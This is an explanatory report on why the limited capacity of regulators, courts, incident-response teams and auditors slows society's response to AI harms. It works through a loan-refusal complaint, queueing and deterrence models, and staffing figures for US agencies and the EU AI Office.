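# Limited capacity of regulators, courts, incident responders and auditors as a bottleneck on society's response to AI harms

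## Who handles AI harms and how a case moves through them

AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and some of those decisions are wrong. The people they harm mostly turn to institutions that are older than the technology. Regulators enforce rules on companies, courts settle disputes, incident-response teams deal with attacks and technical failures as they happen, and auditors check whether a system meets a standard. These institutions work largely case by case, and their staff can finish only a limited number of cases a year. AI adds to their caseload by causing harms that lead to cases and by making complaints and lawsuits on any subject easier to write.

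Some researchers expect AI harm cases to outgrow people's capacity to review them, while others expect institutions to cope as they did with earlier surges. Who is right depends largely on which steps of a case take the most work.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a customer named Marta asks her bank for a loan. The bank's AI system has mixed up her credit record with that of another woman with the same name who stopped paying her debts, and it turns Marta down. The refusal letter mentions her credit score and little else.

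She complains to the bank, gets a form reply, and complains to a regulator. She does most of the work up to this point. She has to find out which office is responsible, collect her papers and write a letter that an official can follow. Many people give up here, which has always kept the number of cases down.

At intake, a clerk registers the complaint, checks that it came to the right office and asks for any missing information. This takes little time per complaint, but even hopeless ones need it. Staff then triage the cases, sorting them by urgency or merit to decide which get attention first, or at all. Weak cases take up staff time mainly at these early stages. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring federal lawsuits in the United States without a lawyer, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting end earlier and are dismissed more often. The extra work for courts may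 therefore come mostly in the first review.

If the complaint has merit, the investigation probably takes the most hours. A caseworker has to get the records from the bank, find the wrong entry, show that it changed the outcome and work out who is answerable. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the bank, the company that built the model or the supplier of the data is at fault when a loan is refused because of biased training data. The caseworker may end up writing to all three.

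If Marta and the bank still disagree, an official or a judge adjudicates, which means deciding an individual case by applying rules to its facts. Adjudication is slow partly because of due process, the protections that the state owes people before it decides against them. They must learn what the case against them is, get a chance to answer it, be given reasons for the decision, and have somebody impartial decide. The bank has these rights too, so a regulator that wants to fine it must first send it the allegations and read its reply, however obvious the mistake looks.

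The loser may appeal, and then a second institution has to read much of the same file. The last step is the remedy. A ruling in Marta's favour does little for her until the bank has corrected her record and reconsidered her application, and if the bank delays, an official has to press it to comply.

One Austrian case passed through a regulator, the courts and a city administration. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer with the initials CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that she went to the Austrian data protection authority. A court later ordered the agency to explain how it had profiled her, and enforcing that order fell to Vienna's city administration, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated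 credit-scoring*. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF reports that Vienna's administrative court held that CK should receive at least the data behind the score, the mathematical formula and the concrete values that went into it.

That court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU ruled that the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that claims that information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests itself. This is expected to put a further burden on the authorities, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. By the time of the ruling, five public bodies had dealt with the case, which began with a refusal over €10 a month.

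### Capacity and backlog

Suppose Marta's regulator has ten caseworkers, each with 1,500 hours a year for casework, and an average complaint takes 30 hours. Its capacity, the most cases it can finish in a given period at the quality the law requires, is then 500 cases a year. Its caseload is the number of cases it has to deal with in that period, and its throughput is the number it does finish. If 600 complaints arrive in a year and staff finish 500, the backlog (cases received but not yet decided) grows by 100.

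If the letters and their attachments then get longer, so that each complaint takes 40 hours, capacity drops to 375 complaints a year and the backlog grows by 225 a year, even though no more complaints are being filed. The workload per case, meaning the staff time that one case takes, has risen, and statistics that only count cases miss this increase.

The condition about quality also matters, because an overloaded office can nearly always finish more cases by looking at them less closely. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives debt collection in the United States as a cautionary example. Debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made it easy to buy old debts and sue over them. Some state courts passed the cases to assistants, and others ran "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards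 of evidence. Getting through cases this way does not count as capacity in the sense above.

A court can also lose capacity by raising its standard for reviewing cases. Staff at the main trial court in Los Angeles manually review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which a creditor can win when the debtor never replies. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that several judges there are considering applying the rules against second-hand evidence more strictly. Each review would then take more work, so the same staff could complete fewer of them.

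### What limits each institution

A regulator's budget limits how many people it can hire, and often it cannot choose its cases. Data protection authorities in the EU handle complaints free of charge. They may charge a fee or refuse a request only in exceptional cases, such as when it is manifestly unfounded or excessive, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Abuse of data protection rights*. The Austrian authority tried to limit people to two complaints a month, according to the campaign group noyb in *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025).

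The CJEU rejected that limit in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025). The complainant had sent the authority 77 similar complaints in 20 months and had also kept telephoning, but the court held that the number alone did not make the complaints excessive. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments* (2026), the authority has to establish an abusive intention from all the circumstances. So it may turn a person away, but establishing that person's intention is itself casework.

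Courts also need enough judges to respond to everything people properly file. Congress controls the number of federal judgeships in the United States, and party politics has long hindered proposals to add more. Curl and colleagues cite a calculation by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that moving all the money for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, into the $9.4 billion federal court system would raise judicial capacity by at most 30 per cent. Arbel thinks an AI-driven rise in litigation would probably require twice the current capacity. Curl and colleagues are less pessimistic and point to other possible sources of money, such as a tax on investors who finance lawsuits.

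An incident-response team is a group of technical staff in a government agency or company that receives reports of security holes, attacks and system failures. It checks whether the reports are real, tries to contain the damage and warns others who may be exposed. Marta's refusal alone would never reach such a team, but it might if the mix-up came from a faulty software update that hit thousands of customers overnight. The team's response would then depend mainly on how many experienced people were available that week. Analysts take time to train, so money granted during a surge does little to help with it. However, such a team usually has far fewer obligations to the sender of a report than a court has to a claimant, so it can set weak reports aside more freely.

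Auditors can start work without a complaint. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and compares the groups using "impact ratios". A similar audit at Marta's bank might show that the system turns down women more often than men, but it would not find one customer's mixed-up file. Auditing also needs trained people, and every published audit gives regulators more to read.

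### Why a small number of cases proves little

Marta's refusal became a case because she suspected a mistake, knew she could complain and reached the right office. If any of these had not happened, the harm would not have appeared in the regulator's figures.

New York State's Comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The department received very few complaints, and 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. The department had also checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

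The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it declined to study why so few people complain. Their consultancy sells help with audits and DLA Piper advises employers, so both have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the figures come from the Comptroller. They are stronger evidence of poor detection than of a staff shortage. More caseworkers would not have fixed the hotline, and the department did not use its written enforcement procedure or the expertise available from the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

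India may be a similar case. Kumar and colleagues note that no consumer cases about AI have appeared in its courts, and suggest the reason may be that enforcement agencies have limited technical capacity and consumers have low awareness. They do not test this explanation. They contrast the lack of consumer cases with the frequent lawsuits over personality rights (a person's control over the use of their name and likeness).

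### Two ways AI adds work

Marta complained because an AI system made a mistake. The number of such complaints depends on how widely banks, employers and agencies use these systems, how often the systems make mistakes and how many people notice, so better systems would lead to fewer complaints.

Better systems would not reduce the other source of work, and might add to it. A chatbot can help someone contest a property tax valuation, claim a benefit or sue a landlord, even when the dispute has nothing to do with AI. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the term agentic flooding for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI agents cause and that strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. An older example suggests that making requests easier can increase demand. When Boston introduced an app for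 requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent.

Much of this new demand is legitimate. Some of it comes from people who always had a good claim but could not face the paperwork. Both sides in a lawsuit can also use cheap drafting tools, and Curl and colleagues expect an arms race in which each party produces more documents to reach the same result. Because judges have to read these documents, Marta would wait longer for her decision even when the extra filings have nothing to do with AI harms. Her bank's lawyers might also slow her own case by filing more.

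### What researchers expect

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI capabilities. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. They see institutions as a source of stability and also as needing serious reform.

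Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials may still take years, so they think the analysis should begin by asking how testing could become faster. One could ask the same about each step of Marta's complaint. Their essay has no caseload figures because it announces a new research organisation, STABL, and sets out a worldview. The bottleneck idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that likens AI to electricity and the internet. The paper with Curl applies the idea to courts, arguing that the speed of human judges limits how much AI can accelerate a case, unless society gives up human judgment.

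Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, is more pessimistic about review. The argument covers fields where errors do grave harm, no mechanical check can settle whether a submission is correct, a person or organisation stays accountable for the errors that come to light, and anyone may submit. Patent examination and litigation qualify, but a hospital whose staff use AI on their own patients does not, because the hospital controls how much work comes in. Naito argues that in qualifying fields the number of submissions and the effort each one needs can grow faster than staff, and that hiring only postpones the day when review becomes nominal. Naito proposes capping what enters review. Naito calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it may not fit every step of a case like Marta's, since software could help spot a mixed-up record.

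Schmitz and colleagues look at how governments dealt with earlier surges and conclude that the available responses will probably stop most flooding. The quickest responses add friction, such as fees, caps on filings or required in-person appointments. These mainly deter people who are poor or less comfortable with computers, so the office copes but some people with good claims drop out. Adding capacity avoids this, but it takes money and advance planning and is hardly feasible once a surge is under way.

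Legal scholars have proposed more ambitious adaptations. Arbel (2025) wants courts to use AI to scale up the legal process rather than fight litigants' use of it. Abramowicz (2026) points out that procedure already depends on the cost of legal work, so cheaper work could allow more cases to reach a verdict. The difficulty is that litigants can start using a chatbot immediately, while courts must first deal with procurement rules, ethics standards and doubts about reliability, as *The New Pro Se* observes.

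Naito and Schmitz and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both think limits on filing work. Much depends on how long the load keeps growing. If people with cheap drafting tools soon file whatever they had been holding back, the surge will level off, and a modest fee or a few more caseworkers may be enough for an office to cope. Those measures will not be enough for long if the load compounds year after year.

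## Mathematical models of queues, growing caseloads and deterrence

A regulator that can finish 500 complaints a year can run into long delays even if only 490 arrive, because complaints come in at irregular intervals and some take much longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides ways to calculate those delays. Other models deal with caseloads that keep growing, and with companies that break rules more readily once they notice that the enforcers are overloaded.

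All of these models derive their results from assumptions. They help identify which quantities matter and where the thresholds lie, but the values of those quantities at a real court or regulator have to come from data.

### Why waits grow before an office is full

Suppose cases arrive at random, on average a of them each month. One official decides them in order of arrival and, when there is work to do, gets through m a month on average. The time each case takes also varies at random. If a is smaller than m, the average time T from a case's arrival to its decision is

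T = 1/(m − a) months.

The formula follows from Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961. The average number of open cases, N, equals the arrival rate, a, multiplied by the average time a case stays open, T, so N = aT. On average, a new case has N others ahead of it. The official needs 1/m of a month for each of these and for the new case, so T = (N + 1)/m. Replacing N with aT and solving for T gives the formula, T = 1/(m − a).

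For an office that can decide 100 cases a month, the averages are as follows.

| Cases arriving per month | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 month (less than a day) | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 month (3 days) | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 month (6 days) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |
| More than 100 | No stable average | Grows without limit |

Going from 90 to 99 arrivals a month adds 10 per cent to the caseload and makes people wait ten times as long, because the official cannot save idle hours for busy periods. With 90 arrivals, a tenth of working hours are free on average, which is enough to absorb the busy periods. With 99, only a hundredth are free, so a busy week leaves a backlog that takes months to clear. Having a tenth of hours free keeps the wait at three days, but a budget committee may take it as a sign that the office has staff to spare.

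Real institutions violate nearly all of the model's assumptions, but some of these violations have little effect on the results. Having several officials instead of one changes the results only slightly. If ten caseworkers each decide ten cases a month, the average time from arrival to decision is about 0.17 months with 90 arrivals a month and 1.06 months with 99. Triage violates the assumption that cases are handled in order of arrival, but if urgent cases take as long as the others, it leaves the average wait unchanged and only affects which cases wait longer.

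Bursts of cases matter more, because they make waits longer than the formula predicts. A faulty software update at a bank, for example, can produce thousands of complaints in the same week. The formula also gives a long-run average, which the office reaches only after cases have arrived at a constant rate for a long time. An office that starts with no backlog and receives 99 cases a month would need well over a decade to get near its average wait of one month. By then its budget and the law would probably have changed, so the figure is more useful as a warning that the office has little spare capacity than as a forecast.

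The most serious departure from the model's assumptions is that staff can speed up by cutting corners, so a small backlog does not prove that an office has enough capacity. Some offices do slow down when they have more work, as the model predicts. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, which found that examination took longer when the office was busier at the time of filing.

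Little's law holds under much weaker assumptions than the formula for T. It requires only that long-run averages are stable, whatever the pattern of arrivals or the order of work, which makes it useful for reading official statistics. If a regulator has 1,200 open complaints and decides 100 a month, the average wait is about twelve months. This is only a rough estimate if the backlog is still growing.

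### When a growing load passes capacity

Naito's claim that hiring only postpones the day when review becomes nominal rests on some short algebra. Let V be the number of submissions in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs for a proper review, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can examine everything properly only if V × L ≤ C. For Marta's regulator, C is 15,000 hours a year.

In the model, the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage g every year. If the number of complaints rises by 20 per cent a year and the time per complaint by 10 per cent, the load rises by 32 per cent a year, because 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The office's capacity grows by the same number of hours each year, a fraction r of what it had at the start.

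Let s be the starting capacity divided by the starting load. An office with room to spare has an s above 1. Its load catches up with capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + rt),

and exceeds it from then on. To see why this must happen, take logarithms of both sides. The left side becomes t × ln(1 + g), a straight line that starts at zero and keeps rising. The right side becomes ln(s) + ln(1 + rt), which starts higher but gets flatter and flatter (or stays level if the office hires nobody). The line must cross the curve at some point, and because the curve never bends upwards, it crosses only once.

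Suppose a regulator gets 250 complaints a year, half of what it can handle, and hires nobody. If complaints grow by 30 per cent a year, the regulator reaches its limit after 2.6 years. Doubling the staff at the start would delay this by another 2.6 years, the time complaints take to double. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in complaints would delay it by only 11.4 years. Doubling the staff gives a somewhat longer delay, about three and a half years, if the regulator also adds a tenth of its starting capacity every year, because the doubling then doubles these yearly additions too.

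Slowing the growth of the caseload has a larger effect than hiring. If the load grew at 15 per cent instead of 30, the regulator could keep up for five years without adding staff. This is why Naito would rather limit submissions than add reviewers.

The proof fails if capacity compounds too. Naito shows that the load then overtakes capacity only if the load grows faster. With the load growing at 30 per cent a year and capacity at 20 per cent, Marta's regulator would fall behind after 8.7 years, and with both growing at 30 per cent it would never fall behind.

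Naito doubts it, because the number of trained reviewers would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output, and expects AI tools to raise each reviewer's output only by a limited factor. If software took over nine tenths of the hours on each case and a person always had to do the remaining tenth, capacity would rise tenfold, once. Caseloads growing at 30 per cent a year would catch up in 8.8 years. If better software kept shrinking the human part, capacity would keep compounding. Naito answers that the person accountable for a decision has to check the software's work, which also takes human time. That seems right for a judge who must read the evidence, but it is less convincing for a caseworker checking whether two customers with the same name have different dates of birth, which a simple comparison settles.

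More accurate AI would not necessarily reduce the number of harmful approvals. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before. This assumes that the share of applications that are harmful stays the same, but better drafting tools might raise or lower it.

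### How much weight the growth model can bear

The growth rates are the weakest part of the model. Naito starts from a study of more than two million preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent, depending on their field and background. Naito converts these one-time increases into growth of 10 to 27 per cent a year by assuming that adoption spreads over a few years, and describes that range as plausible but not established. There is no direct evidence that review time per submission is growing.

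Unlike continued compound growth, a one-time increase in load requires only a one-time increase in capacity. Suppose the load at Marta's regulator grows by 30 per cent a year until it reaches three times its starting level, then stops growing because everyone who wanted to complain now does. If the regulator began with twice the capacity it needed, increasing its staff by half would be enough permanently, and it would have about four years to do so.

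Early figures are not enough to tell these two futures apart. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Naito cites it as evidence of rising volume. A one-month jump could be the start of compound growth, or it could come from applicants filing work they had been holding back.

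The inequality V × L ≤ C is more reliable than the forecasts because it hardly depends on any growth rate. An office without enough hours to review every case properly has to leave some cases waiting or review them less well. Whether and when this happens is an empirical question for each institution.

### Rationing review by counting

Under Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, human reviewers judge the merits of each submission, and the institution rations their time using a score that software calculates. The software counts features such as pages, patent claims and references, divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. If the three features have equal weight, a patent application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references would score 8. The institution also caps the total time its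 reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week.

People who stay within a personal allowance and below a threshold score go straight into the queue. Everyone else must first wait in person for each extra submission. In Naito's illustration, they sit in an office that checks their identity at the start and the end. The base wait is two hours and rises in proportion to how far the score exceeds the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold would mean sixteen hours. The scheme has to use a person's own time because a fee high enough to stop a rich company would shut out nearly everybody else.

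Naito uses the waiting room to prove that such a rule is possible, but does not recommend it. It would be hard on disabled people and people who live far from an office. It would also do little to stop valuable submissions, since companies can hire people to wait. If a submission is worth 10,000 to the company, the wage is 30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to make filing unprofitable.

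The cap protects reviewers from overload, but the backlog still grows if more work enters than the cap allows. If demand compounds, the share of submissions that the institution admits has to shrink towards zero. The cap does make the rationing visible. People can contest a published limit, but they may never find out that an official spent only two minutes on their file.

Naito compared hiring alone with the full design in 100,000 simulated runs. The load passed capacity after a median of five years with hiring alone and eight years with the design. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the design kept the load within capacity longer than hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. Six years looks optimistic, since an AI system can readily shorten a document while packing more into each page. The limit on submissions per person worked better, but it counters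 only growth in the number of submissions. It kept the load within capacity for the full thirty years when review time per submission did not grow.

These results depend on the parameter ranges that Naito chose, and they apply better to some institutions than to others. The preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two submissions a month since 2026. Courts could hardly do the same, as Naito acknowledges, because access to a court is a right. The EU's data protection authorities face a similar constraint because the CJEU ruled against Austria's limit of two complaints a month. The score would also most disadvantage people whose cases are long because their problems are complicated.

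### Delay as a brake on filing

In the models so far, people keep filing however long they have to wait. The legal scholar George Priest, building on work by Richard Posner, argued in 1989 that delay itself keeps cases out of court. Someone who faces a three-year wait may settle for less, take the dispute elsewhere or give up. If the court hires more judges and the wait gets shorter, suing becomes more attractive, and new cases take up part of the added capacity.

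Adding this reaction to the simple queue gives a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose people would file 120 cases a month if decisions were immediate, and each month of average waiting time deters 20 of those filings. An office that can decide 100 cases a month then settles at an average wait of about 1.05 months, with 99 cases arriving each month. It avoids the runaway backlog in the table above because the wait keeps filings just below capacity.

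If the office raises its capacity to 110, the wait falls to about 0.59 month and arrivals rise to 108. If litigants had not reacted, the wait would have fallen to 0.09 month. Most of the new capacity therefore goes to people who would otherwise have stayed away, and the rest shortens the wait. This is disappointing if the aim was speed, but nine more people a month get a decision, and some of them have good claims.

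*The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) tested Priest and Posner's hypothesis at a court that had introduced a programme to reduce delay. The hypothesis predicts that new demand will largely or completely cancel the effect of such a programme. The programme shortened the time to settlement and, in cases that went to trial, the time to a verdict. The study found strong evidence that more cases were filed each year, but no evidence that a larger share went to trial. This supports the idea that shorter waits attract cases, but not the strongest version of the hypothesis, because delay did not return to its earlier level during the study period. The study covers a single court, and something else may have increased filings at the same time.

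Priest's argument makes Naito's forecast less alarming in one way, since a backlog that deters people cannot grow forever. But AI drafting could still lengthen waits a good deal before they level off. In the example above, if it raises the number of people who would file with no wait from 120 to 150 a month, the wait at the office with a capacity of 100 rises from 1.05 to about 2.5 months. The office decides hardly any more cases than before, and new filings settle at almost the same rate, so the longer wait would not show up in either figure.

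Delay may also deter fewer claims. A claimant who has to pay a lawyer in advance will hesitate if the payout is years away. But if a chatbot can draft the claim in ten minutes for almost nothing, even a small chance of a distant payout makes it worth filing. People who cannot wait, such as someone who needs a loan this month, would still drop out, and their claims are not necessarily weak.

### Expected penalties and enforcement swamping

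Enforcement also prevents violations, because companies consider the penalty beforehand. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treats breaking a rule like any other economic choice. If p is the probability of conviction and f is the fine, the expected penalty is p × f. A person who cares only about average gains and losses breaks the rule when the gain exceeds this penalty. A one-in-ten chance of a €1,000 fine therefore deters such a person as much as a certain fine of €100.

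In Becker's model, raising fines is an inexpensive way to make up for a shortage of investigators. If all offenders responded only to the expected fine, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the fine, society would minimise its losses by making convictions very rare and fines very high. In practice, a small company cannot pay more than it owns, and Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is severe. He also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If so, halving the probability and doubling the fine leads to more offences.

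As a first approximation, Becker measures the work of police and courts by the number of convictions, which equals the number of offences multiplied by p, the probability of conviction. An agency that can obtain only a fixed number of convictions therefore cannot choose p freely, because p falls whenever offences increase. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) uses the term "enforcement swamping" for the drop in each violator's chance of punishment when violations outgrow a fixed number of enforcers.

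Suppose a regulator can complete 50 investigations a year, and each one exposes a violation and leads to a fine of ten times what the company gained from it. With 100 violations a year, a violator has a one-in-two chance of a fine, so the expected fine is five times the gain and breaking the rule is unprofitable. If violations rise to 1,000 while the law, the staff and the fine stay the same, the chance falls to one in twenty. The expected fine is then half the gain, so breaking the rule is profitable.

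Now suppose 1,000 companies could each commit one violation a year. Full compliance and full violation can each last indefinitely. If all the companies comply, one that violates will certainly be caught and lose ten times its gain, so they all keep complying. If all of them violate, one that complies gives up its gain to avoid a fine worth only half as much on average, so they all keep violating.

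The tipping point is 500 violations, where the expected fine equals the gain. At 480, violating is slightly unprofitable, so some companies stop, which raises the risk for the rest. At 520, more companies start violating because it is slightly profitable, and the risk to each violator falls. A temporary surge can therefore have a lasting effect. If a new AI tool makes violating so easy that violations jump from 100 to 600 in one year, they may stay high after the novelty wears off. A regulator whose caseload has stopped growing may still have too many cases to deter violations.

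Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, studied this kind of system with game theory and computer simulation. Bond and Hagerty's model in *Preventing crime waves* (2009) also produced more than one stable state when the authorities fix enforcement resources in advance and cannot expand them later. Most regulators with an annual budget are in this position. An agency that could hire investigators as soon as violations rose would keep p from falling and avoid the trap.

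The example makes the companies more alike than they are. Some would comply whatever the odds, and others gain so much from violating that they would do it at almost any risk. If such differences are large enough, the number of violations changes gradually with the number of investigators, and there may be only one stable state. Kleiman assumes only that people offend somewhat less when the risk goes up, not that they are perfectly rational. Swamping still occurs under that weaker assumption, but a sharp tipping point requires people to respond fairly strongly to changes in risk.

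Missed violations also lower the tipping point. If the regulator's staff recognise only half of the violations they examine, the expected fine halves and the tipping point drops from 500 violations to 250. New York City's department found far fewer problems than the state's auditors did in the same bias audits, so its tipping point would be much lower than one calculated from staff numbers alone.

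### Moving from many violations to few

A regulator stuck with 1,000 violations could reduce them by hiring enough staff to carry out just over 100 investigations a year, which would push the expected fine above the gain from a violation. Once the companies have started to comply, it has almost nobody to fine and could go back to 50 investigations a year. Kleiman and Kilmer conclude that more enforcement capacity can reduce the amount of punishment, and that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect.

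It could also escape without hiring anybody, by concentrating on some of the companies. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how with an example of two people. Al and Bob can each comply with a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both break it.

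The authorities then announce that if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al is now certain to face the $15 penalty if he breaks the rule, so he complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too. Nobody pays a penalty, and the authorities have not added any capacity.

The regulator with 1,000 companies could do this in groups. It might announce that it will investigate only the 400 lenders for now. Even if all of them kept violating, each would have a one-in-eight chance of a fine, and the expected fine would be 1.25 times the gain from violating, so every lender does better by complying. The regulator then adds the next group while promising to pursue any lender that relapses. With a first group of 100, the expected fine would be five times the gain. That leaves more margin for companies that doubt the threat or notice it late, but working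 through all 1,000 would take longer.

Meanwhile the other companies can break the rules freely, which is the method's main drawback. Kleiman also warns that results may look bad at first, because offenders need time to notice a change in enforcement. The authorities therefore have to tell people directly what they will punish, and stick with the policy long enough for it to work.

*Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016) applied these ideas to cigarette smuggling and concluded that targeted enforcement is more efficient than unfocused enforcement, and that resources have more effect before an illegal market has grown than afterwards. The study was done under a contract with a subsidiary of the tobacco company Altria, which has an interest in action against smugglers, though the funders had no control over the text. The example above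 also shows why timing matters, since the existing 50 investigations are enough to bring violations down when there are 400 but not when there are 1,000.

Kleiman's examples are HOPE, a probation programme, and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina. In both, officers could identify the people they were warning. A regulator, however, may not know which companies use an AI system to screen customers, and threatening to investigate every violator on a list has little effect if violations are hard to detect. Some institutions also cannot freely choose which cases to pursue. A data protection authority that must handle every admissible complaint can deal with lenders first, but it cannot ignore everyone else for a year.

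### Acting against developers instead of individual users

Many AI violations can come from one product, so a regulator may be able to act against the developer instead of thousands of users. Suppose an image generator makes convincing forged receipts and 10,000 people use it in a year to cheat shops. At 30 hours a case, pursuing all of them would take 300,000 hours. An office with the same capacity as Marta's regulator, 15,000 hours a year, would need twenty years.

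Suppose a case against the developer takes 3,000 hours, a hundred times as long as an individual case, because the company has good lawyers and the technical evidence is difficult. If it leads to a product change that prevents nine tenths of the forgeries, the office has 1,000 individual cases left, which take 30,000 hours. The total is 33,000 hours instead of 300,000. The case against the developer saves time if it prevents more than 100 individual cases.

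Deterrence also works better against a small group. With its 15,000 hours, the office can pursue 500 of the 10,000 users a year, so each has a one-in-twenty chance of a fine. If the fine is ten times the gain, the expected fine is half the gain and users carry on. Suppose 20 developers sell such tools. The office can pursue only five of them a year, but each then has a one-in-four chance of a fine. If that fine is also ten times the gain, the expected fine is two and a half times the gain, which is enough to deter them.

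The office saves time only if the change prevents harm. If users move to another generator the next day, the office will have spent 3,000 hours and still have nearly all its cases. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a later order cannot change the copies people already have. The developer may be in another country, or may have broken no law by selling a general tool that some customers misuse. A broad order could also block legitimate uses, such as making sample receipts for training shop staff.

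The law may also direct the regulator to the wrong party. New York City's Local Law 144 binds employers, so if 300 of them use the same defective hiring tool, the city may have to deal with them one at a time, even though the supplier could correct the tool for all 300 with a single change. Where several companies contributed to a decision, as with Marta's loan, the regulator also has to spend time finding out which of them could fix the problem.

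The argument is strongest when many harms have the same technical cause and one company can remove it. Marta's case might be an example. If the bank's software confuses customers who share a name, an order to the supplier could prevent the same mistake at every bank that uses the software. Customers whom the banks have already turned down would still each need an individual remedy.

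## Staff, budgets and backlogs at regulators with AI duties

Official statistics supply some of the quantities in these models, such as how many people an agency employs and how many cases they finish. They seldom count AI cases separately, and they provide little information about AI harms themselves. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, counts cases by the law that a worker invokes, so a complaint about a hiring algorithm is counted with tens of thousands of others.

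Two other US agencies do much of this work. If Marta lived in the US, she could complain about her loan to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies that deceive consumers, including those that make false claims about AI. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots.

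### Cuts in Washington, hiring in Brussels

The EEOC began October 2025 with 1,809 employees, a sixth fewer than a year earlier, according to its *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026). Its budget for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) was $435 million. For 2027, the White House asked for $455 million and House Republicans proposed $379.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026). At the agency's current cost per employee, the $75.5 million difference between the two proposals would pay for roughly 300 people.

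About 250 people left the FTC in fiscal year 2025, nearly twice the usual number, after it offered staff incentives to leave. Gould (2026), the agency's acting inspector general, adds in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* that it hired only three lawyers between January and September 2025. Congress then cut the FTC's budget by about 10 per cent, to $383.6 million, and told it to spend at least $10 million of that on enforcing the Take It Down Act of 2025, which left about 12 per cent less for everything else. The Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request.

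The CFPB had 1,623 employees in April 2025 and tried to dismiss about 87 per cent of them, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). A federal court blocked the layoffs, but people kept leaving, and by March 2026 the bureau had 1,174 employees. Deputy director Geoffrey Gradler drew up a second plan that would keep 556. In July 2026 the bureau and its staff union agreed to pause the lawsuit over that plan, and the ban on layoffs stays in place during the pause, according to the National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026).

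The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Two units do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks. Together they have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

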